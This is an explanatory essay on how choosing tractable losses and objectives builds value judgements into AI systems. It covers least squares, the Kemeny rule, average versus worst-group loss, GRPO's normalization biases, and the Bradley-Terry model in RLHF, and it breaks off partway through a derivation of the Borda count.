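# How computational tractability shapes the values AI systems optimize

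## What tractability means and how it can decide what a system values

A problem is tractable when someone can solve it with an acceptable amount of computation, data or engineering effort. Tractability matters in machine learning because engineers build most learning systems by optimization. They define a loss, which is a number that measures how badly the system is doing, and a computer adjusts the system to make that number small. Some losses are much easier to work with than others. But choosing a loss often also means choosing what counts as a good result, and for whom. A method that builds in such a judgement has a normative commitment, even if nobody intended it, and engineers who adopt the method because it is tractable adopt the commitment too.

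Suppose a council asks five residents how many hours a day a street should stay closed to cars, and the answers are 0, 0, 1, 2 and 12. The council wants one number as close as possible to all five. The textbook approach minimizes the sum of the squared distances, which gives the mean, 3 hours. Minimizing the sum of the plain distances gives the median, 1 hour. Squaring gives distant answers more weight, so the resident who asked for 12 hours has the most influence on the mean. If that resident had said 22, the mean would have risen to 5, but the median would have stayed at 1. The choice of formula here decides whether one strong wish outweighs several mild ones, which is an old dispute in ethics and voting theory.

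With five numbers, both formulas are quick to compute, but in a model with thousands of adjustable parameters, the difference in computing time can matter. The squared distance has a smooth slope everywhere, so a computer can find the best fit for a linear model by solving a set of equations directly. The plain distance has a kink at zero and requires a longer search. Besides being easier to compute, squares give the best estimate when measurement errors follow a bell curve. Someone who uses them may have chosen them for that reason, or may have just kept the software's default setting.

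### Three kinds of cost

Computation is the resource that theorists can analyze most precisely. The Kemeny rule, for example, combines several people's rankings of the same options by finding the single ranking that disagrees with the voters on the fewest pairs. Ten options have about 3.6 million possible orders, and twenty have more than two billion billion. The problem is NP-hard, which means that a fast method for solving every instance would also give fast methods for tens of thousands of other problems that have gone without one for decades. *Kemeny Rank Aggregation is NP-Hard for Three Voters* (2026) reports that three voters are enough to make the problem this hard. Fitzsimmons and Hemaspaandra showed in *Kemeny Consensus Complexity* (2021) that even checking whether a proposed ranking is a correct answer is hard in the same general sense.

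Results like these concern the worst case. For a committee with eight options, a computer can try all 40,320 orders in well under a second. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow writes in *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), on the blog Computational Complexity, that hard problems in theory could coexist with solvers that "work just fine on the problems we actually care about". So a designer who rejects a rule because it is NP-hard has not yet shown that it would take too much computation for the number of options involved.

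The theoretical boundary also moves. In October 2026 OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which said that 3-SAT, a basic logic problem with $n$ variables, needs time of at least $2^{cn}$ for some constant $c > 0$. Anthropic published its own refutation in *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026). P versus NP, the question of whether NP-hard problems such as Kemeny's have fast algorithms, remains open, and Fortnow notes in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that the new method yields no new results for problems such as the travelling salesman. The refutation has not lowered computing costs either. Szeider (2026), in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that even the better version of OpenAI's algorithm amounts to exhaustive search on every input with fewer than $2^{131071}$ variables and clauses, far more than any computer's memory could hold.

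Data collection costs money because people have to produce the data. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) estimates that collecting human preference data to train a language model costs roughly $100,000 to $1 million, more than open research groups could afford in the years after ChatGPT. When the right data are expensive, developers may use cheaper data instead. *Optimization's Neglected Normative Commitments* (Laufer, Gilbert and Nissenbaum, 2023) describes a well-known example, a medical risk algorithm studied by Obermeyer and colleagues. Health systems applied it to 200 million Americans a year to decide who should get extra care. The algorithm was meant to identify health needs, but its developers trained it to predict patients' future health costs. Black patients had historically had less access to care, so the algorithm recommended fewer of them for extra help.

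Engineering effort is the time and skill needed to make a method run. According to Lambert, reinforcement learning, in which a model tries things and receives a score, requires a far larger investment in infrastructure than training directly on examples. A method can be easy in one of these three respects and hard in another. A computer needs very little time to find a Kemeny ranking of eight chatbot answers, but each judge has to read and rank all eight answers for every question.

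### Where values enter an optimization

Laufer and colleagues divide the life cycle of an optimization into modelling, measurement, computing and application. In modelling, someone picks an objective to maximize or minimize, the decisions that can change, and the constraints that any solution must satisfy. Measurement connects these to data. For instance, a delivery company that assumes a fixed fuel efficiency for its trucks doesn't have to record speeds, traffic lights and fuel grades. Computing produces a solution, and application puts it into practice, which may change the data for the next round.

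Values can enter at any of these stages. One of the paper's examples is a city that wants affordable transport. The city can contract with private companies that maximize profit, subject to a required level of service in low-income neighbourhoods, or it can set up a public agency that maximizes access, subject to a budget. Both arrangements consider access and money, but a constraint gives no reason to do better than the minimum, so the companies will tend to provide only the required service.

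Tractability can determine the choice of loss from the start. Laufer and colleagues write that in machine learning the decision sometimes comes down to a measure that is "computationally easy to work with". They don't say how often this happens or give an example at that point, so the remark shows little more than that it can happen. They say more about the computing stage, where a problem may be too hard to solve as written. The usual remedy is to replace it with an easier problem, called a relaxation. They define a minimization problem $Q$ as a relaxation of $P$ if $Q$ permits every solution that $P$ permits, and the objective of $Q$ is never higher than that of $P$ on those solutions. The best value of $Q$ is then a lower bound on the best value of $P$, but the solution that reaches it may break a rule that $P$ imposed, possibly one included for ethical reasons.

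An approximation algorithm, by contrast, keeps the original problem and accepts a solution provably within some factor $\alpha$ of the best. Laufer and colleagues accept either technique when people report the gap. They object to calling the result "optimal" without saying what the shortcut changed, a practice they expect more from companies in a hurry than from research papers.

In fair classification, tractability has been the stated reason for replacing a fairness measure, and the effect of the replacement can be measured. Suppose a bank wants its loan model to approve about the same share of applicants in two groups. The difference between the two shares depends on yes-or-no decisions, so it changes in jumps as the model changes. This makes the problem non-convex, which means a search can get stuck at a solution that is not the best. *Fairness-aware Classification* (2018) therefore replaces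 the difference with convex surrogates, smooth substitutes that avoid this difficulty, so that the problem "can be efficiently solved".

The surrogate changes what the system optimizes. It responds to how far each applicant's score is from the approval line, whereas the original rule depended only on which side the score fell. *Fair and Accurate Regression* (2024) compared two earlier convex approximations with a tighter relaxation on a fair logistic regression problem. The earlier approximations produced a model close to one with all weights at zero, which treats everyone alike but has no predictive power. The tighter relaxation achieved a better trade-off between fairness and accuracy at every strength of the fairness penalty tested. The earlier approximations had therefore sacrificed more accuracy than the fairness goal required, without anyone having to choose that trade-off.

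### How human judgements train a language model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the standard way to train language models using human judgement. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) describe the reference version in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. They used it at OpenAI to turn GPT-3 into InstructGPT, and OpenAI then followed the same methods for ChatGPT. GPT-3 had learned to predict the next piece of text on web pages. A model trained this way may respond to a question about the capital of France with more questions about capitals.

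The work begins with supervised fine-tuning. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, who wrote examples of good answers, and the model learned to imitate those answers on about 13,000 prompts. The resulting model answers questions, though not always well.

Comparisons come next. For each prompt in a set of 33,000, a contractor saw between four and nine answers and ranked them. A ranking of nine answers contains 36 pairwise comparisons. From these the researchers trained a reward model, a language model altered to put out a single number, so that the answer people preferred would get the higher score. (The link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry formula, in which only the difference between two scores matters.)

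Then comes policy optimization. The language model, now regarded as a policy, that is, a rule giving each possible response a probability, writes answers to some 31,000 prompts. The reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. No person judges these answers during training. In its usual form, the goal is

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D,\; y\sim \pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[\,r_\theta(x,y)\,\big]\;-\;\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\big].$$

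Here $x$ is a prompt from the collection $D$, and $y$ is the policy $\pi$'s response to it. The reward model, with learned parameters $\theta$, gives that response the score $r_\theta(x,y)$. The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ stands for an average, so the first term is the average score of the policy's responses. The reference policy $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the model after supervised fine-tuning. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far $\pi$ has moved from $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ by averaging $\log\big(\pi(y\mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$ over $\pi$'s own responses. The number $\beta$ sets how strongly this divergence is penalized. If $\pi$ gives a response a probability of 0.20 where $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ gave it 0.05, the logarithm is about 1.39, and with $\beta = 0.1$ the penalty lowers that response's score by about 0.14.

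Notation varies between authors. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, write the penalty's weight as $1/\beta$, so a large $\beta$ means a weak penalty. InstructGPT also had a term that rewarded the model for still predicting ordinary web text, because without it performance fell on some standard language tests.

According to Lambert, developers have since added reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check, and some train separate specialist models and merge their skills into a single model. RLHF remains part of the training process.

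The InstructGPT paper says that its procedure fits the model to the preferences of a particular group, mostly the team's contractors and researchers, and that the contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time. During training, the team told the contractors to put helpfulness to the user first, even when a request might be harmful, because doing otherwise would have required difficult design decisions that the team left for later. In the final evaluations, the team told them to put truthfulness and harmlessness first, "since this is what we really care about". The difficulty of those design decisions therefore determined, for the time being, which value the training data would favour.

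### Four questions and two kinds of evidence

It is easy to tell a story in which a cheap method won because it was cheap and brought its values along. To test the story for a given method, one has to ask:

1. What reason did the people who adopted the method give?
2. What value judgement follows from the mathematics, whatever their reason was?
3. What would a costlier alternative be, and what is its price in computation, data or engineering effort?
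4. Has anyone shown that the alternative changes how the trained system behaves?

The last question matters because a commitment on paper can make no difference in practice. If the five residents had answered 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, the mean and the median would both have been 2 hours, so the choice of formula would not have affected the result. The third question tests whether a method really requires too much computation, since one that was impractical in 2017 may be easy to run now.

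Ouyang and colleagues designed InstructGPT's training pipeline partly to save computation and partly for other reasons. They used a reward model with 6 billion parameters because it "saves a lot of compute" and because training one with 175 billion could be unstable. They had contractors rank whole lists of responses to speed up data collection. Processing all the comparisons from one list together saved computation and, they found, made the reward model more accurate on new data. They added the KL penalty to keep the policy from exploiting errors in the reward model, a reason unrelated to computation.

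None of this is visible in the formulas. Laufer and colleagues make a similar point about a shirt company whose optimization picks the cheapest textile supplier, a factory with dangerous working conditions. The company may not have known about the conditions, or it may have left them out on purpose. The optimization problem is identical in both cases, so only outside evidence can tell them apart. Outside evidence is also needed to show that people chose a method because it was easy to compute. If being easy to compute counted as proof of that motive, every such method in use would confirm the theory, including those that people chose because they worked better, earned more money or had a good argument behind them.

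A reason that the adopters wrote down is therefore stronger evidence than one that somebody infers later from how easy the method was to use. Written reasons can still mislead, because authors tidy them up for publication, companies seldom print commercial ones, and the inventor of a method may have had a motive that later users never considered. An inferred reason can still be correct, but it should be labeled as an inference. In the medical case, ease of getting data is a reasonable guess at why the developers chose to predict costs, since bills are already in a database while a clinician has to assess need. But Laufer and colleagues do not report the developers' reason, and whoever pays for care also has a direct financial interest in knowing what patients will cost.

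## Averaging the loss over all examples

The choice between squared and plain distances, which changed the street's closing hours from one to three, is more than two hundred years old. Astronomers and surveyors often had more observations than unknowns, and errors in the observations meant that no single answer fitted them all. In 1757 Roger Boscovich proposed fitting a straight line by minimizing the sum of the absolute errors, and gave a geometric method for doing it. Adrien-Marie Legendre published the method of least squares in 1805, in a work on the orbits of comets. He thought no other principle was more exact or "easier to apply", so convenience was part of the case for squares from the start.

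Legendre also wrote that least squares keeps extreme errors from dominating. It does this by pulling the answer towards outliers, such as the resident's request for 12 hours, so that no single gap stays very large.

Pierre-Simon Laplace started from the absolute error and arrived at squares anyway. Every error, Laplace wrote in *Théorie Analytique des Probabilités*, "must be considered as a disadvantage or a real loss", as in a game of chance, and the sensible aim is to make the average loss small. Suppose each observation $i$ gives an equation $\varepsilon_i = p_i z - \alpha_i$, where $z$ is the unknown, $p_i$ and $\alpha_i$ are known numbers and $\varepsilon_i$ is the error. Laplace multiplied each equation by a factor $m_i$, added them up and set the total error to zero, which gives $z = \sum m_i\alpha_i / \sum m_i p_i$. With a great many observations, the error of this result follows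 a bell curve, and its average size is proportional to

$$\frac{\sqrt{\sum m_i^2}}{\sum m_i p_i}.$$

This is smallest when each $m_i$ is proportional to $p_i$, which gives the least-squares answer. For two observations with $p = 1$ and $p = 3$, equal factors give 0.354 and the least-squares factors give 0.316. (Two observations are far too few for the theorem, but the arithmetic is the same.) Laplace concluded that the method is preferable whatever law the individual errors follow, but that was too strong. *The Method of Least Squares*, a survey of the historical proofs, points out that the argument fails for the Cauchy distribution, whose extreme values are so common that averaging more observations does not help. Laplace also considered only answers that are weighted sums of the observations, which excludes the median.

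Carl Friedrich Gauss was more open about the judgement involved. His first derivation, in 1809, assumed that the arithmetic mean of repeated measurements is their most probable value, but he later preferred an argument that does not need this assumption. In the *Theoria combinationis* of 1823 he treated errors as losses, as Laplace had, but let the loss grow with the square of the error. He held that mathematics cannot settle whether an error of double size is just as bad as a single error made twice, or worse, and that his own convention was to some degree arbitrary, but no more so than Laplace's. He defended the square as the simplest suitable function and said that the absolute value breaks continuity and is harder to analyse. In 1821 he had also written that the square had other important advantages, although any other even power would have been possible.

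Gauss then proved what is now called the Gauss-Markov theorem. According to *On the nineteenth-century origins of significance testing and p-hacking* (2026), least squares has the smallest variance among unbiased linear estimators when the individual errors are unbiased and independent. Variance is the average squared deviation, so the theorem justifies least squares only to someone who already measures loss by squares, and critics accused Gauss of begging the question. His followers, who cared about computational accuracy and efficiency, soon dominated astronomy and geodesy.

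The written evidence that tractability influenced the choice of squared errors is unusually good. Legendre and Gauss both gave ease as a reason, and Gauss knew that he was settling a question of value by convention. But neither gave it as the only reason, and Laplace's theorem supported squares without assuming a preference for them. Squares reduced hand calculation and mathematical effort. Since the middle of the twentieth century, linear programming has made absolute errors practical too, so anyone who uses squares on a small dataset today needs a different justification.

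### Who pays for a better average

Whether an engineer squares the errors or not, the next step is usually to add them up and divide by their number. Machine learning calls this empirical risk minimization. Given $n$ training examples $z_1,\dots,z_n$ and a loss $\ell(\theta; z_i)$ for a model with parameters $\theta$, training looks for the parameters that minimize

$$\hat R(\theta) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(\theta; z_i).$$

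Averaging the loss is principled because, if future cases come from the same source as the training examples, the average over a large sample is close to the expected loss on future cases. Statistical learning theory, which Vladimir Vapnik helped found, studies when this holds for the model that training selects.

Averaging also has a computational advantage. The slope of an average is the average of the slopes, so a few dozen examples drawn at random give an estimate of the slope that is right on average, even when the dataset has a billion examples. Engineers can therefore adjust the model after each small batch instead of processing the whole dataset for every step. The largest loss among several groups lacks this property. Small samples are noisy, so the largest of several estimated losses tends to be too high, and computing it requires knowing which group each example belongs to. It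 is a plausible inference that this convenience helped averaging spread, because training at the current scale depends on small batches.

An average counts every example equally, so a group counts in proportion to its size in the data. If 90% of the examples come from one group of users and 10% from another, an engineer who chooses between two models by their average loss gives the first group's average loss nine times the weight of the second's.

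| Model | Loss, 90% group | Loss, 10% group | Average loss | Worst group's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.150 | 0.60 |
| B | 0.17 | 0.20 | 0.173 | 0.20 |

Model A has the lower average loss. Compared with B, its loss is 0.07 lower per example in the large group, which reduces the average by $0.9 \times 0.07 = 0.063$, and 0.40 higher per example in the small group, which raises the average by only 0.040. The increase per example in the small group is almost six times the decrease per example in the large group. An engineer who minimized the worst group's loss would choose B.

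The decision also depends on how somebody collected the data. If the small group supplied more than about 15% of the examples, B would have the lower average as well. Nothing about the two groups' needs or the two models would have changed. (Some philosophers defend adding up everyone's welfare on principle, as John Harsanyi did, but that argument counts people, and a training set may contain a thousand examples from one person and none from another.)

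The disadvantage can grow over time if badly served users leave. Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, modelled a service that retrains on data from whoever still uses it. If a service has 900 majority users and 100 minority users, and the loss is the share who quit in each round, model A retains 810 and 40. The minority's share of users falls from 10% to 4.7%. The average loss also falls, from 0.150 to 0.124, although the model has not improved for anyone. The next round of training gives the minority's losses even less weight. Hashimoto and colleagues proved that repeatedly minimizing average loss can make even an initially fair arrangement drift this way.

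Their remedy does not require knowing who belongs to which group. The designer specifies the smallest minority share to protect, and training concentrates on the examples whose loss exceeds a cutoff. If a group of at least that size is doing badly, many of its examples will be above the cutoff. In a test, Mechanical Turk workers used autocomplete to type tweets in African American English or Standard American English, and the remedy increased satisfaction among those typing African American English. The researchers inferred the effect on who stays from the workers' answers, not from watching users leave a live product, so the experiment supports the claim about unequal service better than the claim about departures.

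### Minimizing the worst group's loss

When the groups are known, a designer can target the worst of them directly. Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2020) developed the standard method for neural networks, group distributionally robust optimization or group DRO, in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*. With $m$ groups, and $R_g(\theta)$ for the average loss in group $g$, the objective is

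$$\min_{\theta}\;\max_{q}\;\sum_{g=1}^{m} q_g R_g(\theta),$$

where the weights $q_g$ are at least zero and sum to one. For any fixed model, the weights that make the sum largest put everything on the group with the highest loss, so this equals minimizing the worst group's loss. The weights are useful because they can change gradually during training:

1. Assign every training example to a group and give all groups the same weight.
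2. Pick a group at random, draw an example from it and compute the loss.
3. Multiply that group's weight by $\exp(\eta \times \text{loss})$, where $\eta$ is a small step size, and rescale the weights so that they sum to one.
4. Adjust the model to reduce the loss on that example, with a step proportional to the group's weight.
5. Go back to step 2.

With $\eta = 1$ for simplicity, one such update under model A would move the weights of the two groups in the table from 0.50 each to 0.38 for the majority and 0.62 for the minority. The weights keep moving until the two groups' losses are equal, whether because the minority's falls or the majority's rises.

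Sagawa and colleagues tested the method on tasks in which a misleading cue works for most examples. One task was to recognize blond hair in photographs of celebrities. Blond men made up less than 1% of the training photographs, so a network could do well on average by associating blondness with women. Ordinary training reached about 95% accuracy overall and 41% on blond men. Group DRO with the usual settings also reached 41% on blond men. The network was large enough to fit every training example, which brings both the average loss and the worst group's loss close to zero. The two objectives gave different results when the researchers kept the network from memorizing the training photographs, either by stopping training early or by penalizing large weights much more strongly. With the stronger penalty, group DRO reached about 87% on blond men, compared with 38% for averaging, though its overall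 accuracy was roughly two points lower.

The worst-group objective can change what a model does, but replacing the formula was not enough on its own. In *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2022) tested whether the new formula was needed at all. They discarded examples from the larger groups until all groups were the same size, then minimized an ordinary average. This came within about a point of group DRO on the blond-hair task and did slightly better on a task with birds against misleading backgrounds. On a language task, judging whether one sentence contradicts another, group DRO kept a lead of about nine points. In their experiments, group labels mattered more for choosing among finished models than for training them.

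In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022), Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson trained a network by ordinary averaging and then refitted only its last layer on a small set with balanced groups. This matched or beat much more elaborate methods on the image tasks. The network had evidently learned what a blond man looks like during the original training, but its last layer gave that information too little weight. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) had already reported that carefully tuned averaging did as well as a range of specialized methods, including group DRO. Its benchmark measures accuracy on a kind of data absent from training, such as sketches after training on photographs, so the result is weaker evidence about accuracy on a known minority group.

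These results are evidence against needing a special algorithm, but they do not make the plain average neutral. Someone who balances the groups has decided that a small group should count as much as a large one. In the example above, balancing is enough to favor model B, whose balanced average loss is 0.185 against 0.350 for A. The alternative to the plain average therefore needs little extra computation. Most of the added work is in the data, because someone has to decide which groups matter and label at least some examples accordingly.

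Balancing and worst-group training can still disagree. A model C might have a loss of 0.05 for the majority and 0.22 for the minority, making it much better than B for the majority and slightly worse for the minority. Balancing would favor C, whose balanced average is 0.135, while worst-group training would favor B, however much better C was for the majority. Many people who object to A would also object to that. A group can also have a high loss because its examples are inherently unpredictable, for instance because many of them are mislabeled. Worst-group training then focuses on a group for which no model can do much better. In *Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift*, Agarwal and Zhang (2022) suggested comparing each group's loss with the lowest achievable for that group, which must also be estimated.

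Bai, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization with Flexible Sample Queries*, describe minimizing the exact worst-group loss as a game in which one player adjusts the model and the other adjusts the group weights. In each round, earlier algorithms had to draw either one example from every group or a single example in total. Sampling every group is awkward when human reviewers or medical experts can label only a few cases at a time, and drawing a single example requires many rounds. The new algorithm accepts any number in between. To come within $\epsilon$ of the best possible worst-group loss for $m$ groups, it needs on the order of $m\log(m)/\epsilon^2$ examples, which grows slightly faster than the number of groups.

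That guarantee assumes convex losses, and neural network losses are not convex. Khan and Xu (2026), in *A variance reduced framework for (non)smooth nonconvex-nonconcave stochastic minimax problems*, write that reliable and efficient algorithms "remain largely unexplored" for games that are irregular for both players. Group DRO is easier because its objective is a weighted sum from the second player's side. Even so, in the guarantees that Khan and Xu list for comparable problems with a continuing stream of data, the number of examples grows as $\epsilon^{-6}$ or $\epsilon^{-8}$, where $\epsilon$ is the tolerated error. Halving that error would multiply the number of examples by 64 or 256, and the result would only be a point that no small step improves. These are worst-case bounds, and Sagawa and colleagues trained their networks without coming near them. As with the Kemeny rule, the theory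 gives a designer less reason to avoid the objective than it first seems to.

### Averages inside reinforcement learning

Averages also determine what a language model learns when it is trained on problems with checkable answers. A common method is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which researchers at the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). The older method, proximal policy optimization (PPO), trains a second model, the critic, to predict how well an answer will turn out, and rewards the policy (the model giving the answers) for doing better than predicted. *DeepSeekMath* drops the critic mainly for tractability, because a critic is usually about as large as the policy and takes a lot of memory and computation. The paper adds a performance reason: a critic is hard to train when the only reward comes at the end of an answer.

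GRPO replaces the critic with an average. The policy writes $n$ answers to the same question, and a checker gives each answer $j$ a reward $r_j$, often 1 for correct and 0 for wrong. With $\mu$ for the mean of these rewards and $\sigma$ for their standard deviation, the advantage of an answer is

$$A_j = \frac{r_j - \mu}{\sigma + \varepsilon},$$

where $\varepsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. Training makes the tokens (pieces of words) of an answer more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. In the usual version, as Panaganti, Liang and colleagues (2026) set it out in *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning*, the contributions of an answer's $L_j$ tokens are averaged, so each token carries a weight of about $A_j/L_j$. A limit on the size of each update and the KL penalty complete the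 method.

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) showed in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* that both divisions introduce a bias. With the division by length, if a wrong answer has an advantage of −1, each token of a 200-token version gets a penalty of 0.005, while each token of a 2,000-token version gets 0.0005. Long wrong answers are therefore penalized less per token than short ones, and short correct answers are reinforced more per token than long ones. Liu and colleagues argued that this division caused part of the growth in answer length during such training, especially in wrong answers. Many researchers had interpreted that growth as a sign that the model was learning to reason more carefully.

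Dividing by $\sigma$ changes how much each question counts. Suppose the policy writes ten answers per question. If five are correct, $\sigma$ is 0.5 and the advantages are +1 and −1. If only one is correct, $\sigma$ is 0.3, and the advantages are +3 for the correct answer and about −0.33 for each wrong one. The absolute values of the ten advantages sum to 10 for the first question and 6 for the second. Without the division, they would sum to 5 and 1.8. The division therefore raises the second question's weight from 36% to 60% of the first's, and it does the same for an easy question with nine correct answers. If all ten answers are correct or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the question.

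Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, worked out what such a procedure maximizes. If $p$ is the policy's chance of answering a question correctly, training without the division maximizes the average of $p$ over all questions. With the division, and ignoring details such as the update limit, it maximizes the average of $2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$. The slope of that function is $1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, which is 3.3 at $p = 0.1$ and 2 at $p = 0.5$. Raising $p$ by one percentage point therefore counts for more on a question the policy almost always fails or almost always solves than on one it solves about half the time. This weighting would be hard to defend as a considered view about which questions matter, and the method's inventors described the division simply as normalizing the rewards.

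The length bias seems to have arisen in a similar way. Liu and colleagues also found it in several widely used open-source versions of PPO, although the published formula doesn't call for it. They conjectured that programmers had carried over the habit of dividing by length from pretraining. In pretraining, every text fills a window of the same length, so the division keeps the numbers stable without changing the relative weights. In reinforcement learning, answers differ in length, so the same division changes what training rewards.

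Liu and colleagues' version, Dr. GRPO, removes the bias by leaving out the division by $\sigma$ and dividing by a constant instead of the answer's length. In their experiments, wrong answers no longer grew as much in length, and accuracy stayed about the same. *DAPO* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes an open-source training system that instead averages over all the tokens in a batch, so a long answer carries more total weight than a short one. The system also skips questions whose answers are all correct or all wrong. Both methods still average the loss, but they weight the same answers differently.

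In January 2026, Panaganti and colleagues at Tencent combined GRPO with group DRO. They argue that uniform averaging wastes computation on problems the model can already solve and trains too little on difficult ones. Their method groups problems by difficulty, measured by how often at least one of eight attempts succeeds, and updates the groups during training. One variant, Prompt-GDRO, raises the weight of groups with a high average loss, much as in steps 3 and 4 above. It uses the average loss within a group, not the total, so that a group does not gain weight just by containing many problems. A second variant, Rollout-GDRO, does not change the weights. It shifts attempts from problems with predictable results to those with uncertain ones, keeping the total number of attempts fixed.

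They trained three sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3 model on about 14,000 mathematics problems and measured how often at least one of eight attempts was correct. Compared with standard GRPO, Prompt-GDRO improved this rate by 9.7% for the 1.7-billion-parameter model, 13.1% for the 4-billion model and 9.0% for the 8-billion model. Rollout-GDRO improved it by 10.6%, 10.6% and 9.2%. These are relative gains, so a model that solved half the problems would solve about 55% after a 10% improvement.

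The method uses the mathematics of a worst-group objective for a different purpose. Panaganti and colleagues justify it by efficiency and accuracy, and their groups contain problems rather than people. During training, the extra weight moved to the "reasoning frontier", their term for problems that the model could almost solve. The hardest problems gain little from reweighting because the method multiplies GRPO's advantages by the weight of the bin, and those advantages are all zero when every answer is wrong. The researchers used four answers per problem in training, so a problem that the model solves 5% of the time produces four wrong answers in about 81% of draws, and the model learns nothing from those draws at any weight.

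## Turning pairwise choices into scores with the Bradley-Terry model

A program can check the answer to a mathematics problem but can't reliably check whether a condolence letter has the right tone. For tasks like writing the letter, developers usually show people two responses and ask which is better. People find this easier than ranking many responses or writing a good one themselves, as Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang point out in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (2025). Reinforcement learning needs a number for every response, so developers usually use the Bradley-Terry model to turn these choices into scores.

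### From chess players to chatbot responses

The model began as a way to rate chess players. In 1929 the mathematician Ernst Zermelo gave each player $i$ a strength $u_i$ and assumed that player $i$ beats player $j$ with probability $u_i/(u_i+u_j)$, so a player of strength 3 would beat a player of strength 1 in three games out of four. Zermelo chose the strengths that made the observed results most probable, a procedure called maximum likelihood, and applied it to the New York tournament of 1924. According to *Extreme Score Distributions in Countable-Outcome Round-Robin Tournaments of Equally Strong Players* (2026), Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered the model in 1952, and so did Ford in 1957. Bradley and Terry wrote about experiments in which judges compare items two at a time.

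In 1959 Robert Duncan Luce proposed a model of choice among any number of options, in which the probability of choosing an option is its strength divided by the total strength of all the options. *A continuous rating method for preferential voting* (2008) notes that Zermelo's model is the case with two options. Under Luce's model, adding a third option lowers the probability of choosing each of the first two but doesn't change the ratio between those probabilities.

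Louis Thurstone's rival model of 1927 assumed that performance varies around an average according to a bell curve. Zermelo's formula corresponds to a slightly different curve and is simpler to calculate. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, attribute the formula's use in chess ratings to "a better empirical fit and mathematical convenience".

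In 2017 Paul Christiano and colleagues used the Bradley-Terry model to train simulated robots and Atari-playing programs from people's choices between short video clips. They justified it by analogy with chess ratings, using the difference between two clips' scores to estimate how likely a person is to choose one over the other. Sun and colleagues write that neither this paper nor the later ones on language models, including the InstructGPT paper, explained what must be true of human judges for the analogy to hold. Procaccia and colleagues say that researchers typically fit a single Bradley-Terry model because it is simple and because the algorithm has no information about how many annotators there are. Because this explanation comes from later authors, the evidence that tractability drove the choice is weaker than it is for least squares.

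It is unclear how much the newest commercial models depend on the formula. Halpern and colleagues still called it widely used in June 2026, but a survey is weaker evidence of what a laboratory does than the laboratory's own report. Sun and colleagues name two large systems as examples, InstructGPT and Meta's Llama 2, which date from 2022 and 2023.

### The formula and its assumptions

Work on language models uses the logarithm of the strength, $r(y)=\log u(y)$, as the score of a response $y$. The chance that a person prefers $y$ to another response $z$ is then

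$$P(y\succ z)=\frac{e^{r(y)}}{e^{r(y)}+e^{r(z)}}=\sigma\big(r(y)-r(z)\big),\qquad \sigma(t)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}.$$

In the Bradley-Terry model, two options with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being chosen. A one-point lead raises the higher-scoring option's chance to 73%, and a two-point lead raises it to 88%. Adding 10 to every score leaves these probabilities unchanged, because they depend only on the difference between scores.

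For each recorded choice, in which someone preferred $y^+$ to $y^-$, the loss is

$$\log\Big(1+e^{-(r(y^+)-r(y^-))}\Big).$$

The loss is 0.31 when the preferred response scores one point higher than the other and 1.31 when it scores one point lower. The Bradley-Terry model is a special case of logistic regression, as Butler notes in *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model*, so statisticians already had standard tools for fitting it. The loss is convex when each response has its own score.

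Reward model training data has too few comparisons per response to estimate each response's score independently. Sun and colleagues contrast this with Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between competing chatbots. In the data they cite, 130 chatbots took part in 1.7 million comparisons, an average of more than 26,000 each. A response in a reward model's training data usually appears in only one. Developers therefore train a neural network to predict the score from the response's text, much as analysts predict a new sports team's strength from its players and budget.

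The formula assumes that every response has one true score, the same for all annotators. It also assumes a strict form of transitivity. If people prefer A to B by odds of two to one, and B to C by the same odds, they must prefer A to C by four to one.

The Bradley-Terry model treats disagreement between annotators as noise. In Sun and colleagues' account, each annotator adds a personal bias to each of the two true scores before comparing them, and the difference between the biases is a new random draw every time. This is reasonable in chess, where a stronger player sometimes has a bad day, but with human values the same data can have another cause. InstructGPT's contractors agreed with each other 73% of the time. We would expect that rate if every annotator picked the better response 84% of the time and made a random error otherwise. We would also expect it if 84% of annotators always wanted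 one kind of response and 16% always wanted the other, and the loss would be the same.

### Why the scores follow the Borda count

When annotators disagree, the fitted scores still rank the responses, and the mathematics determines the ranking. Suppose people compare every pair of responses to a prompt equally often, and each response can have any score. Let $P(y\succ z)$ now be the actual share of people who prefer $y$ to $z$.

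1. Up to a constant factor, the total loss is $-\sum_{y\neq z}P(y\succ z)\log\sigma(r(y)-r(z))$.
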